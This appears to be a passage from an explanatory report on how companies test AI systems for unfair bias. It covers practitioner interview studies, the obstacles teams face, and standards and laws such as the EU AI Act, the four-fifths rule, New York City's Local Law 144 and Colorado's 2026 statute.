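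Regulation also has an uneven effect. Studies of regulated fields such as human resources and healthcare found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the support or expert staff to do it, so the tests remained largely ad hoc. Black and colleagues' participants, by contrast, reported a required procedure at every regulated lender they described. This may be because financial regulators inspect the work.

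The age of the interviews can't explain the conflict, because De Souza Santos and colleagues held theirs in June and July 2024, well after the change that the review describes. Papers can still appear years after their interviews. Yan and colleagues, for example, interviewed their participants in 2022 and published in 2025. But such delays make recent papers reflect older practice, so they would lead the review to understate progress, not exaggerate it.

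Regional differences are harder to judge, partly because the review gives conflicting figures on where participants came from. It reports in one passage that 130 of the 161 papers included American participants, and in another that about 38% did. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Practice in South America could well differ from that in the United States. But 74% of the respondents in the survey of 28 practices were European, and their use of fairness testing was limited even though the review found consistently higher awareness of responsible AI among Europeans.

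Nearly all of this evidence on both sides comes from people describing their own work. Interviewees may want their employer to look good, and many of the people Holstein and colleagues approached declined to take part, often because they feared bad publicity or revealing trade secrets. Relying on self-reports therefore makes every estimate less certain, but it doesn't favour either account.

Most likely, specialists at some large companies and staff at regulated lenders follow real procedures, while many other developers still improvise.

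### Published procedures and published test results

A company's own description of its procedure would be better evidence than an interviewee's statement that one exists. The review excluded papers of this kind, because it covered only studies that gathered evidence from practitioners through methods such as interviews and surveys. One of the papers it left out is the account by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues of fairness at LinkedIn. Their work on the "People Also Viewed" list amounts to five steps:

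1. Check in stored data whether women and men with the same score from the model get the same results.
2. If they don't, adjust the scores until they do.
3. Compare the adjusted model with the old one in an A/B test.
4. Look for side effects, such as unwanted messages.
5. Release the new model to everyone only if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

Another team could repeat the first three steps without asking the original engineers. The fourth step depends on thinking of the right side effects, and the fifth depends on someone's judgement of what "clearly" means. A single example also doesn't show how many of the company's other models go through the same steps.

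The lenders, by contrast, have a procedure that covers whole classes of models. The account of it comes from researchers' interviews, which suggests that a company can have a procedure without publishing it.

A company can also publish a fairness test without having a procedure for acting on the result. Developers of language models often release a *system card*, which describes a model and the tests they ran on it. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners increasingly use such documents. Suppose a card reports that a chatbot relied on a stereotype in 3% of its answers to 1,000 questions. Readers still wouldn't know whether 3% is a pass, or whether the company would have delayed the release at 10%.

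A few additions would make the result much better evidence of a procedure. The company could state the highest acceptable figure before running the test and say who decides what happens if the model exceeds it. It could also ask each new model the same questions, since figures from different questions can't be compared. If last year's model scored 5% on those questions, readers could see that the company repeats the test and that the result has improved.

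Even a strict procedure covers only what the test measures. A chatbot could answer all 1,000 questions without using a stereotype and still give women less ambitious career advice than men. A company would find this only by comparing the advice the chatbot gives to women and men.

Little independent evidence exists about fairness testing at the companies that build the most advanced models. Most of the studies in the review concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI. They call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed of development may create different problems. Without such research, outsiders have to judge these companies' testing largely from what they choose to publish.

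## Why many teams have no fixed procedure

De Souza Santos and colleagues identified five challenges in fairness testing at the South American company: poor or unrepresentative data, lack of time, a shortage of suitable tools and metrics, gaps in the teams' knowledge and diversity, and unpredictable models. These make the tests hard to run but don't fully explain why nobody writes them down. A team that is short of data could still record which groups it wants to compare and how large a gap it would accept. Other studies point to causes in how companies organise the work, such as low priority, unclear responsibility and lost records.

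### Different meanings of "fair"

A team can't write a test until its members agree on what they are testing for. When Boufaied and colleagues asked 26 practitioners to define fairness, 12 talked about the quality and balance of data, 10 about how the model behaves and 4 about ethical responsibility. Teammates with these views would write different procedures. One might count the women in the training data, another might compare approval rates for women and men, and a third might ask whether the team had reported its work honestly. Only the comparison of approval rates would catch a program that learned from balanced data and still rejected women more often than men.

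Even a formally worded requirement can leave out what a tester needs. One practitioner described turning a fairness concern into the requirement "the model shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". A tester would still have to ask how consistent the predictions must be. The requirement also compares types of road rather than groups of people, so it concerns fairness only if, say, poorer districts have different types of road from richer ones.

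*Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports interviews with 21 experts on machine-learning fairness from universities and industry. One expert had seen people use "fairness" for almost any need that wasn't about profit. A team that did this eventually decided to name each need separately, and could then think about how to address each one.

Clearer language doesn't remove conflicts between people's interests. Smith also studied Kiva, a website where people lend money to small borrowers. Ranking riskier loans higher would help borrowers in unstable places, but lenders would lose more money and might have less to lend next time. Ranking safer loans higher would protect lenders but further exclude those borrowers. Some fairness metrics also conflict mathematically, and Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) report that official guidance mostly doesn't explain which form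 of fairness to choose in such cases.

But disagreement about definitions can't be the whole explanation. The American lenders in the study by Black and colleagues also disagreed about which disparities count as a failure, yet every regulated firm that participants described had a required procedure. The lack of an agreed definition better explains why companies' procedures differ than why some companies have none.

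### Features and deadlines come first

Boufaied and colleagues asked how teams weigh fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Four of the 26 participants treated fairness as a core value, six treated it as negotiable, and 16 left it out of the decision. One of the four said the team puts fairness first and extends the deadline if necessary. One of the six would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. One of the 16 called fairness "the last priority".

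Participants answered similarly when choosing between fairness and missing features. Sixteen put features first, five put fairness first or gave both equal weight, three neglected fairness entirely, and two said it depended on the feature. One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

These counts are approximate because the paper gives two participants as examples of both the negotiable and the excluded view. Even without those two, more than half of the participants left fairness out.

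When fairness is a low priority, it can stay that way. A data science manager said that teams would put fairness aside unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement, and a developer said there had been no trade-off to make because there was no requirement. Writing a requirement takes time, so a team that only makes time for written requirements may never start working on fairness.

When the interviewers asked what made fairness hard to apply, 12 participants named problems with data and only one named lack of time. Perhaps people who don't see fairness as part of their job don't notice that they have no time for it. Participants in the South American study complained about time more directly, and one said that "great pressure to deliver quick results" had impaired the team's critical analysis of bias.

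More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. This work includes privacy, explainability and other topics as well as fairness, and the count doesn't show how many companies have the problem. The papers describe product teams setting the timetable and budget, managers assigning engineers to the main model first, and leaders resisting fairness work that would cost money or delay a launch.

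Earlier research cited by Yan and colleagues suggests that organisations may also avoid fairness assessments that no law requires, because finding unfairness could increase their legal liability. A written procedure would add to that worry because it leaves a dated record of every failed test.

### Missing data about the people affected

To compare groups, a team has to know who belongs to them. Two of the experts Smith interviewed lacked the demographic data to do this at their companies. Without it, one said, the team had to find "more creative ways to do this kind of analysis".

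Data can be missing because privacy law or company policy restricts what a team may collect, or because the data belongs to someone else. One practitioner told Boufaied and colleagues that only about 40% of the data from organisations such as banks was visible. A company that builds a language model may have no access to information about users, because the firms that build products on the model hold it. Some groups are also rare in the data. A participant in the South American study said the lack of data on under-represented groups made it hard to test how well the model worked for them.

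A company could write an excellent procedure and still lack the data to carry it out. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, 500 of them from a minority, and asks for their ethnicity on an optional form. If a fifth of each group answers, the bank can identify 100 minority applicants. If it approved 40% of those, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, twice the 5-point gap in approval rates that the bank allows. The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't.

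One substitute is the *Gini coefficient*, which measures inequality without sorting people into groups. It is 0 when every musician on a streaming service gets the same exposure and close to 1 when one musician gets nearly all of it. Like the Atkinson index that LinkedIn used, it can't show whether women or men get less.

### Responsibility without authority

De Souza Santos and colleagues asked participants who was responsible for testing for bias. The paper doesn't quote their answers, but it reports that data scientists and programmers do most of the checking, with little involvement from testers. The researchers say this is because existing methods concentrate on designing datasets and evaluating models. In software companies, testers usually write the test plans and rerun them, so leaving them out may be one reason the tests stay informal.

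Managers don't seem to make up for the lack of a fixed procedure. When Boufaied and colleagues asked who interprets fairness requirements, nine participants named technical or subject experts, seven named mixed teams, and only four named managers or other leaders.

A dedicated fairness team helps only if others have to follow its advice. At the companies Yan and colleagues studied, most engineers could choose whether to act on the fairness team's comments. The engineers also didn't share a vocabulary with the legal, data and fairness teams, which made the advice harder to apply even when they wanted to.

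Smith's interviews show the same problem from the evaluators' side. One expert said that "if you do not own the model", there is little you can do without the product team's support. Product teams sometimes said they were interested but had no time that quarter, and asked the evaluators to come back in three to six months. Evaluators often couldn't choose the definition of fairness either, because a product manager or someone more senior had already chosen it.

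Moving the evaluators into the product team would give them better access, but it would also expose them to the team's deadlines and its incentive to release quickly. One expert considered that conflict of interest a good reason to keep them separate. An outside team with the power to delay a release would avoid both problems. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies assign explicit responsibility and dedicated staff, and provide a route for raising concerns. Some researchers have proposed review boards for algorithms, but the review found that these are rare and often lack clear authority.

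### Lost records and little training

Ten of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said their organisation had no official documentation of fairness requirements. One said everything happened through internal meetings. Eleven used shared platforms such as Jira, which tracks tasks, or Google Drive, though having shared files doesn't necessarily mean a team has a fixed procedure.

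Code without an explanation is hard to reuse, as some of the engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed found. Suppose a new employee at the bank finds a program called "gap_v2" that outputs 0.08. This could be an 8-point gap in approval rates or in recall, between women and men or between old and young, and the employee can't tell whether 0.08 was a pass. Writing a new metric may well be quicker than finding out. In a field study by Passi and Jackson, which Deng and colleagues reviewed, a team kept poor notes on how it had chosen its metrics, which made its evaluation results ambiguous.

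Few people have the training to write a good procedure. More than 120 papers in the review found that practitioners often lack expertise or training in responsible AI, even when it is their job. Some who wanted to use fairness toolkits didn't understand the difference between equal approval rates and equal recall. A fairness procedure also requires explaining test results to managers, which engineers often hadn't learned to do, and turning policies into instructions that engineers can follow, which specialists in law or ethics struggled to do.

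In the South American study, one participant said that testing AI was new to many people on the team. Another said that the team's lack of diversity made some types of bias harder to identify. Training can teach a team statistics, but it is less likely to make up for a lack of colleagues who would notice that a system fails for people like them.

Unpredictable models make the lack of expertise worse. Participants described a model that sometimes gave meaningless answers and sometimes seemed very reliable. De Souza Santos and colleagues call this challenge "model interoperability and black-box behavior", though they probably mean interpretability, since they discuss how hard it is to understand a model's decisions. The review found that practitioners struggle even to define a fair output for generative AI, because the range of possible answers is so large.

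### Settling for a satisfactory test

*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025) describes how these pressures shape the tests that specialists do run. The paper draws on the 21 interviews in Smith's dissertation. It identifies three constraints: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need for support from the organisation's leaders. These constraints lead evaluators to *satisfice*, or look for a satisfactory result instead of the best one. The researchers call this process of compromising under constraints *pragmatic fairness*.

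Competing interests affect the threshold. Several experts set no limit on unfairness and instead made the model as fair as they could without harming its performance by more than a fixed amount. Suppose the bank allows accuracy to fall by at most 1 percentage point and has three versions of its loan program:

| Version | Accuracy | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 88% | 20 points |
| First alternative | 87.5% | 14 points |
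| Second alternative | 86% | 4 points |

The team would choose the first alternative, which is an improvement, but its gap is still nearly three times the bank's 5-point limit. Under this rule, no version can fail for being unfair.

Lack of access to users affects whose experience the team tests. Asking users about an unreleased feature can be too great a risk to a company's reputation, even if the users sign confidentiality agreements. One team therefore kept test accounts with different profiles, such as a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the system recommended to each. The expert who described this knew that it was not the same as recruiting a real nurse there.

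Teams need buy-in from executives, so they tend to choose simple metrics that executives understand and problems that have already embarrassed the company. They look for complaints on social media and in customer-service records. These complaints help them justify the work, but they appear only after someone has been harmed.

Smith acknowledges that such compromises can make harm worse, but argues that imperfect work is better than none. This is reasonable as long as the team is open about what it left out. Otherwise people may assume that a test good enough for the company's leaders should also satisfy its users.

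The study by Smith and colleagues is probably the one the review cites as evidence of dedicated testing pipelines. The two descriptions are compatible, because a team can run the same tests every month even if it chose the groups, metric and threshold according to what the company would tolerate.

### Whether a fixed procedure would be better

Some improvisation may be justified, because products harm different people in different ways and a procedure designed for one may miss the main risk in another. If the sign-language team followed a checklist for loan programs, it would compare women and men but probably wouldn't include people with missing fingers. At Kiva, a rule that always favoured the riskier borrowers would be as hard to defend as one that always favoured lenders. More than 100 papers in the review found existing tools and guidelines too abstract for real projects, and a single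 procedure for every product could easily have the same fault.

A fixed checklist can also become a formality. Practitioners in several studies feared that their companies' processes were already becoming bureaucratic exercises. Deng and colleagues relate this fear to the legal scholar Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Employers set up compliance structures, and courts treated them as evidence of diligence even when practices hadn't changed. A company could similarly use a fairness test that its products always pass as evidence of diligence without changing its practices.

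A procedure can fix the steps and leave the choice of metric to each team. It could require every team to name the people its product might harm, choose groups and a metric, and write down why. Each team would then set the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results, name the person who can stop the release, and store the data, code and results where others can find them. No single limit would suit every product, because a 5-point gap in recall means something different from a 5% change rate in a paired test.

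Some fixed steps even help a team adapt. One of Smith's experts suggests writing out in plain English what a rise or fall in a metric would mean for a person affected by the system, then asking how the metric could improve without advancing the original goal. For example, a bank could narrow the gap in approval rates between women and men by rejecting more men. A team that wants to help women get loans would then know to track women's approval rate as well as the gap.

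The best evidence for this kind of procedure comes from lending, where the firms that Black and colleagues studied followed broadly similar steps but used different rules to decide whether a model passes. Checklists provide some support too, since practitioners have begun to adapt them to their own projects. One of Smith's experts had a standard list of 12 or 15 personal characteristics. For each feature, the team chose the most useful ones to test, and the list at least makes it possible to see which ones they skipped.

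But a procedure is easy to ignore if nobody enforces it. The data science manager who told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness needed to be a product requirement had planning templates that put fairness on meeting agendas, and documents that broke down results by gender, age and region. Yet the paper lists this manager among the 16 participants who left fairness out of the decision when it competed with other goals. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) also cites earlier research that found gaps between how designers intended fairness tools to work and how people used them, partly because of organisational factors.

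The evidence therefore favours a flexible procedure over a rigid checklist or improvisation, but it mostly concerns what people will use. In a 2024 study by Bogucka and colleagues, developers and compliance specialists helped design an AI impact assessment template. The review reports that the template was praised as practical, but that doesn't show that the resulting products were fairer. Only two of the 161 papers in the review ran controlled experiments, and the review describes no comparison of products made with and without a fixed procedure.

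A company with 70 teams could run such an experiment by giving the procedure to a randomly chosen half of them and having outsiders test all the products a year later. With 35 teams in each group, the company could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall from 65% to 30% in the share of products with a serious fairness bug.

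## What standards and laws prescribe

Standards bodies and lawmakers have written a great deal about bias in AI, but most of the published rules let the company decide which groups to compare, which metric to use and how large a gap is acceptable. A tester also needs to know how often to test and who checks the work.

### Voluntary standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC first published ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias in AI, in 2021. According to Adam Smith's slides *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023), the report defines 23 types of bias and describes ways to assess and treat them. Singapore Standards eShop lists a 2026 national edition as current, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026), which covers every phase from data collection to use. A technical report provides information but sets no requirements for companies to meet. For example,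 a bank could read about demographic parity and equalized odds in it, but would still have to choose between them.

A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, covers how to treat unwanted bias in models that predict a category or a number. Europe's standards bodies released their version in November 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), and it applies to organisations of any size. It covers the loan program, because "approve" and "reject" are categories, but not a chatbot's free-text advice.

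IEEE, an association of engineers, published standard 7003-2024 in January 2025. Teams that follow it keep a "bias profile", a running record of who might be affected and what the team decided about bias at each stage. Someone who later finds a leftover program like "gap_v2" could use this record to look up what it measures.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, the American standards agency NIST asks companies to evaluate fairness and bias and to document the results. It also recommends regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system. This would address a weakness at the South American company, where the person who adjusted a model probably often judged the result too. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

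The standard most likely to change practice in Europe is prEN 18283, on managing bias. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes it as still in development, and DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists a draft dated November 2026. If the European Commission accepts the final version, authorities will presume that companies following it comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers.

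The draft's scope includes bias that the companies building and using a system don't want "according to their specification of the AI system". If a company specifies no limit on bias, its system can't exceed one, as with the definition of a fairness bug. The scope also refers to the AI Act, which may stop companies from excluding bias from the scope by not specifying a limit.

### The duty to examine data in the EU

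The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, including programs that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The current rules on data, set out in the European Commission's *Article 10*, require companies to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Companies must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

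The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and take account of where the company intends to use the system. That requirement would apply to a model like the Boston mortgage one whose gap widened outside the city.

Article 10 includes no metric, threshold or list of groups. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies, points out that the law leaves much of the technical detail to them. The Commission's summary of Article 10 states imprecisely that data must be free of errors, while the binding text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

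Article 10 also covers data rather than decisions, so a bank could examine its data carefully and still have a program that rejects qualified women. Annex IV of the act fills some of this gap by requiring technical documentation that includes the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, along with test logs and dated, signed test reports. A company that kept all of this would have most of what it needs to repeat a test.

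None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved the starting date for uses such as lending and hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Delays in the standards were one reason for the amendments.

A system already in use on the starting date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A bank could release its loan program in November 2027 and have no duty under Article 10 unless it later changed the design significantly. The exemption could discourage a thorough repair if the repair counted as a significant change.

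In most cases the company assesses its own compliance. Among the listed high-risk uses, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces. After release, each company monitors its system under a plan it writes itself. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for these plans.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

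European data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. This makes it hard to check whether a system treats people worse because of these characteristics. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines the AI Act's original exception to this restriction, where non-discrimination law and data-protection law conflict. The 2026 regulation replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which already applies.

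Gender and age aren't special categories, so a bank can compare women with men under the ordinary data-protection rules. To compare ethnic groups, it has to meet six further conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the bank protects them with state-of-the-art measures such as replacing names with codes.
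3. The bank controls and documents access, and only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The bank records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Whether a company meets the first condition depends on how well synthetic data can replace real data. In the chest-scan study by Ibrahim and colleagues, synthetic patients gave better estimates than real test data for small groups and worse ones for large groups. A company might therefore have good grounds for using real data on its largest minorities but weaker grounds for the smallest.

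The fourth and fifth conditions protect privacy but make good testing harder. An outside auditor counts as another party, so the bank may have to run the auditor's calculations itself. A fairness regression test needs the same data after every change to the system, but Article 4a requires the bank to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. If the gap returned a year later because the applicants had changed, the bank would have to collect the data again.

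The original exception covered only companies that provide high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers companies that use such systems and companies that build or use other AI. The regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and could shut some groups out of public services. Article 4a allows these additional companies to use the exception but does not require them to test.

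### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

American law has long recognised *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group without discriminatory intent. The four-fifths rule is a rough test for this. It compares a group's selection rate with the rate for the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning. The bank's loan program has a ratio of 0.6, well below that threshold.

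In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the rule to California guidance from 1972. They found no official reason for the 80% threshold. According to one account they quote, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The state's consultants couldn't run statistical tests in the field, so they used the rule to decide when a test was unnecessary.

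Federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 hiring guidelines. At the time, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and had to decide which to pursue. The agencies explained that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

A court looks at more than a ratio. It must first choose the right population for comparison. To judge whether a fire service in Brooklyn hires too few women, for example, it could compare the staff with the people of Brooklyn or of all New York. A statistical test must then show a disparity, and the employer's practice must have caused it. The employer can still defend the practice as necessary for the business. In lending, regulators may ask whether another model would be less discriminatory and still provide enough value.

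The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily explain a difference of two people. If another hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, yet the 8-point gap is more than 11 standard errors wide. The rule flags only the first employer. Watkins and Chen report that courts give more weight to significance tests, and that one federal court found meeting the rule wasn't enough to defeat a discrimination claim.

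Their main complaint is that computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule into a formula, named it "disparate impact" and built it into popular fairness toolkits. A developer could conclude that a model is legal because it scores 0.85, or illegal because it scores 0.75, but the score doesn't establish either. The error is worse outside hiring. Federal fair lending rules, for example, don't mention four-fifths, so a bank that applies it to loans is using a rule of thumb from another field.

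The ratio is still useful because it is easy to compute and explain, and a team can reasonably use it to decide what to investigate first. A toolkit would mislead fewer people if it labeled the result a selection-rate ratio and showed a confidence interval beside it.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, tells testers more precisely what to calculate than any of the standards. An employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The auditor calculates

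impact ratio = selection rate for a category / selection rate for the most selected category

The city's rules require this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations matter, as an invented audit of 400 applicants shows:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
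| White men | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.60 |

The tool selects 38% of men and 32% of women, a ratio of 0.84. The figures for white and Black applicants are also 38% and 32%. Both ratios are above four-fifths, and the low selection rate for Black women is visible only when applicants are grouped by race and sex together.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each category that scores above the median. They may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't cover age or disability.

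It also sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish the 0.60 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found reports from 18 and notices from 13. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. But employers with worse results may have been less willing to conclude that the law applied to them, so the published ratios can't show how fair hiring tools are in general.

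Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Federal policy and Colorado's new law

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the federal equal-credit rules, which it writes. In December the Justice Department removed it from its civil-rights rules for organisations that receive federal money.

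Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue. Many states also have their own laws. Companies still have reasons to test for disparate impact, but a federal regulator is now less likely to ask for the results.

Colorado has also weakened its rules. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the governor signed a replacement, which drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

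The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It applies from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. A company must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role, and they can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. Both the developer and the company using the tool must keep records for three years.

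The law does not require testing for bias, and human review is a poor substitute for a test. Someone who reviews one rejected loan application may notice a wrong income figure, but can't tell from that application that the program rejects women twice as often as men.

The law may even discourage testing. Developers must tell their customers about a tool's "known risks", so a developer that tests and finds a gap has something to disclose, while one that never tests may not. Other provisions give developers a reason to test, because they may have to pay for their own mistakes. Developers and their customers can both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault, and the new law voids most contracts that would shift this liability from one to the other.

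The table compares the adopted standards and laws on the five points a tester needs. It leaves out the European draft, which may still change.

| | Groups | Metric | Acceptable gap | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 and TS 12791 | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses | Throughout the system's life | Company |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Company chooses and records | Company chooses and records | Company chooses and records | Throughout the system's life | Company |
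| NIST framework | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses | Regularly | Independent assessors or staff who didn't build the system |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027 for lending and hiring) | Those at risk of illegal discrimination or other serious harm | Company chooses | Not stated | Before release, then under the company's own plan | Usually the company, then public authorities |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations | Impact ratio | Not stated | Every year | Independent auditor |
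| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No duty to test | – | – | – | Attorney general, for notices and records |
| US employment law on disparate impact | Those the law protects | Usually a significance test | Depends on the case | When someone challenges a practice | Courts |

### Whether rules have changed how teams test

The best evidence that laws can get companies to test AI systems for fairness is the required testing at the regulated lenders in the study by Black and colleagues. The study has no comparison from before the rules existed, so it can't show how much of the testing the law caused.

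New York's law has led to some audits that probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, but it hasn't made them routine. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people involved in the audits and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system. Auditors had trouble getting data, and there was wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

There is hardly any evidence on whether the voluntary standards have changed what companies do. A company can adopt IEEE 7003 without announcing it, and several of these standards are too recent for interviews from 2024 or earlier to show an effect.

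The four-fifths rule has changed fairness testing, though not in the way the officials who wrote it intended. Californian officials settled on the figure in 1972 to save time, and it is now part of software that developers use around the world.

### Whether regulators should name a metric

Law professors Bambauer and Zarsky argue that regulators demand fairness without deciding which kind. They imagine a court choosing among three programs that predict which defendants are dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but overstates the risk more often for Black and male defendants. The second errs equally often for every group but makes slightly more errors overall. The third is as accurate as the first and has equal error rates like the second, but needs more private data about defendants. In their view, none of the official frameworks they examined establishes which program the court should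 choose.

Bambauer and Zarsky add that officials then criticise companies for neglecting whichever kind of fairness the companies didn't choose. A White House document from 2022 gave the example of a lender that charged graduates of a historically Black university more to refinance a student loan. The underlying study compared three fictional applicants who differed only in where they studied: Howard, New Mexico State or New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky raise two questions that the document doesn't answer: whether the accusation of racial bias would hold if graduates of a mostly white university with similar career prospects had been offered the same rate as Howard's, and whether it matters how often Black and white borrowers on the same terms default.

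They warn that rules like this will either become a box-ticking exercise that almost any system can pass, or leave companies to learn the standard only after breaking it. Where the law sets no priority, they propose counting a system as "fair enough" if its developers made the trade-offs deliberately and carefully.

There are good reasons not to prescribe one metric. When base rates differ between groups, equal approval rates and equal error rates conflict, and which matters more depends on how a mistake would harm the people affected. A required metric can also miss unfair treatment entirely. The hypothetical program that chose applicants of one race at random and those of the other by their savings would have a perfect impact ratio of 1.0.

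If the choice of metric is left open, a company can choose its metric after seeing the results and still defend the choice sincerely. A "fair enough" standard doesn't remove this problem.

A law could instead prescribe what companies report and leave them to argue about what is fair. It might require selection and error rates for each group, the number of people behind each figure, and a statement, written before the test, of which gap matters most and why. The required figures would have to vary by use, since a bank can't calculate recall for people it never lent to. Someone would also have to check that companies post their reports, because New York already requires a report and most of the employers in the study by Wright and colleagues had not posted one.
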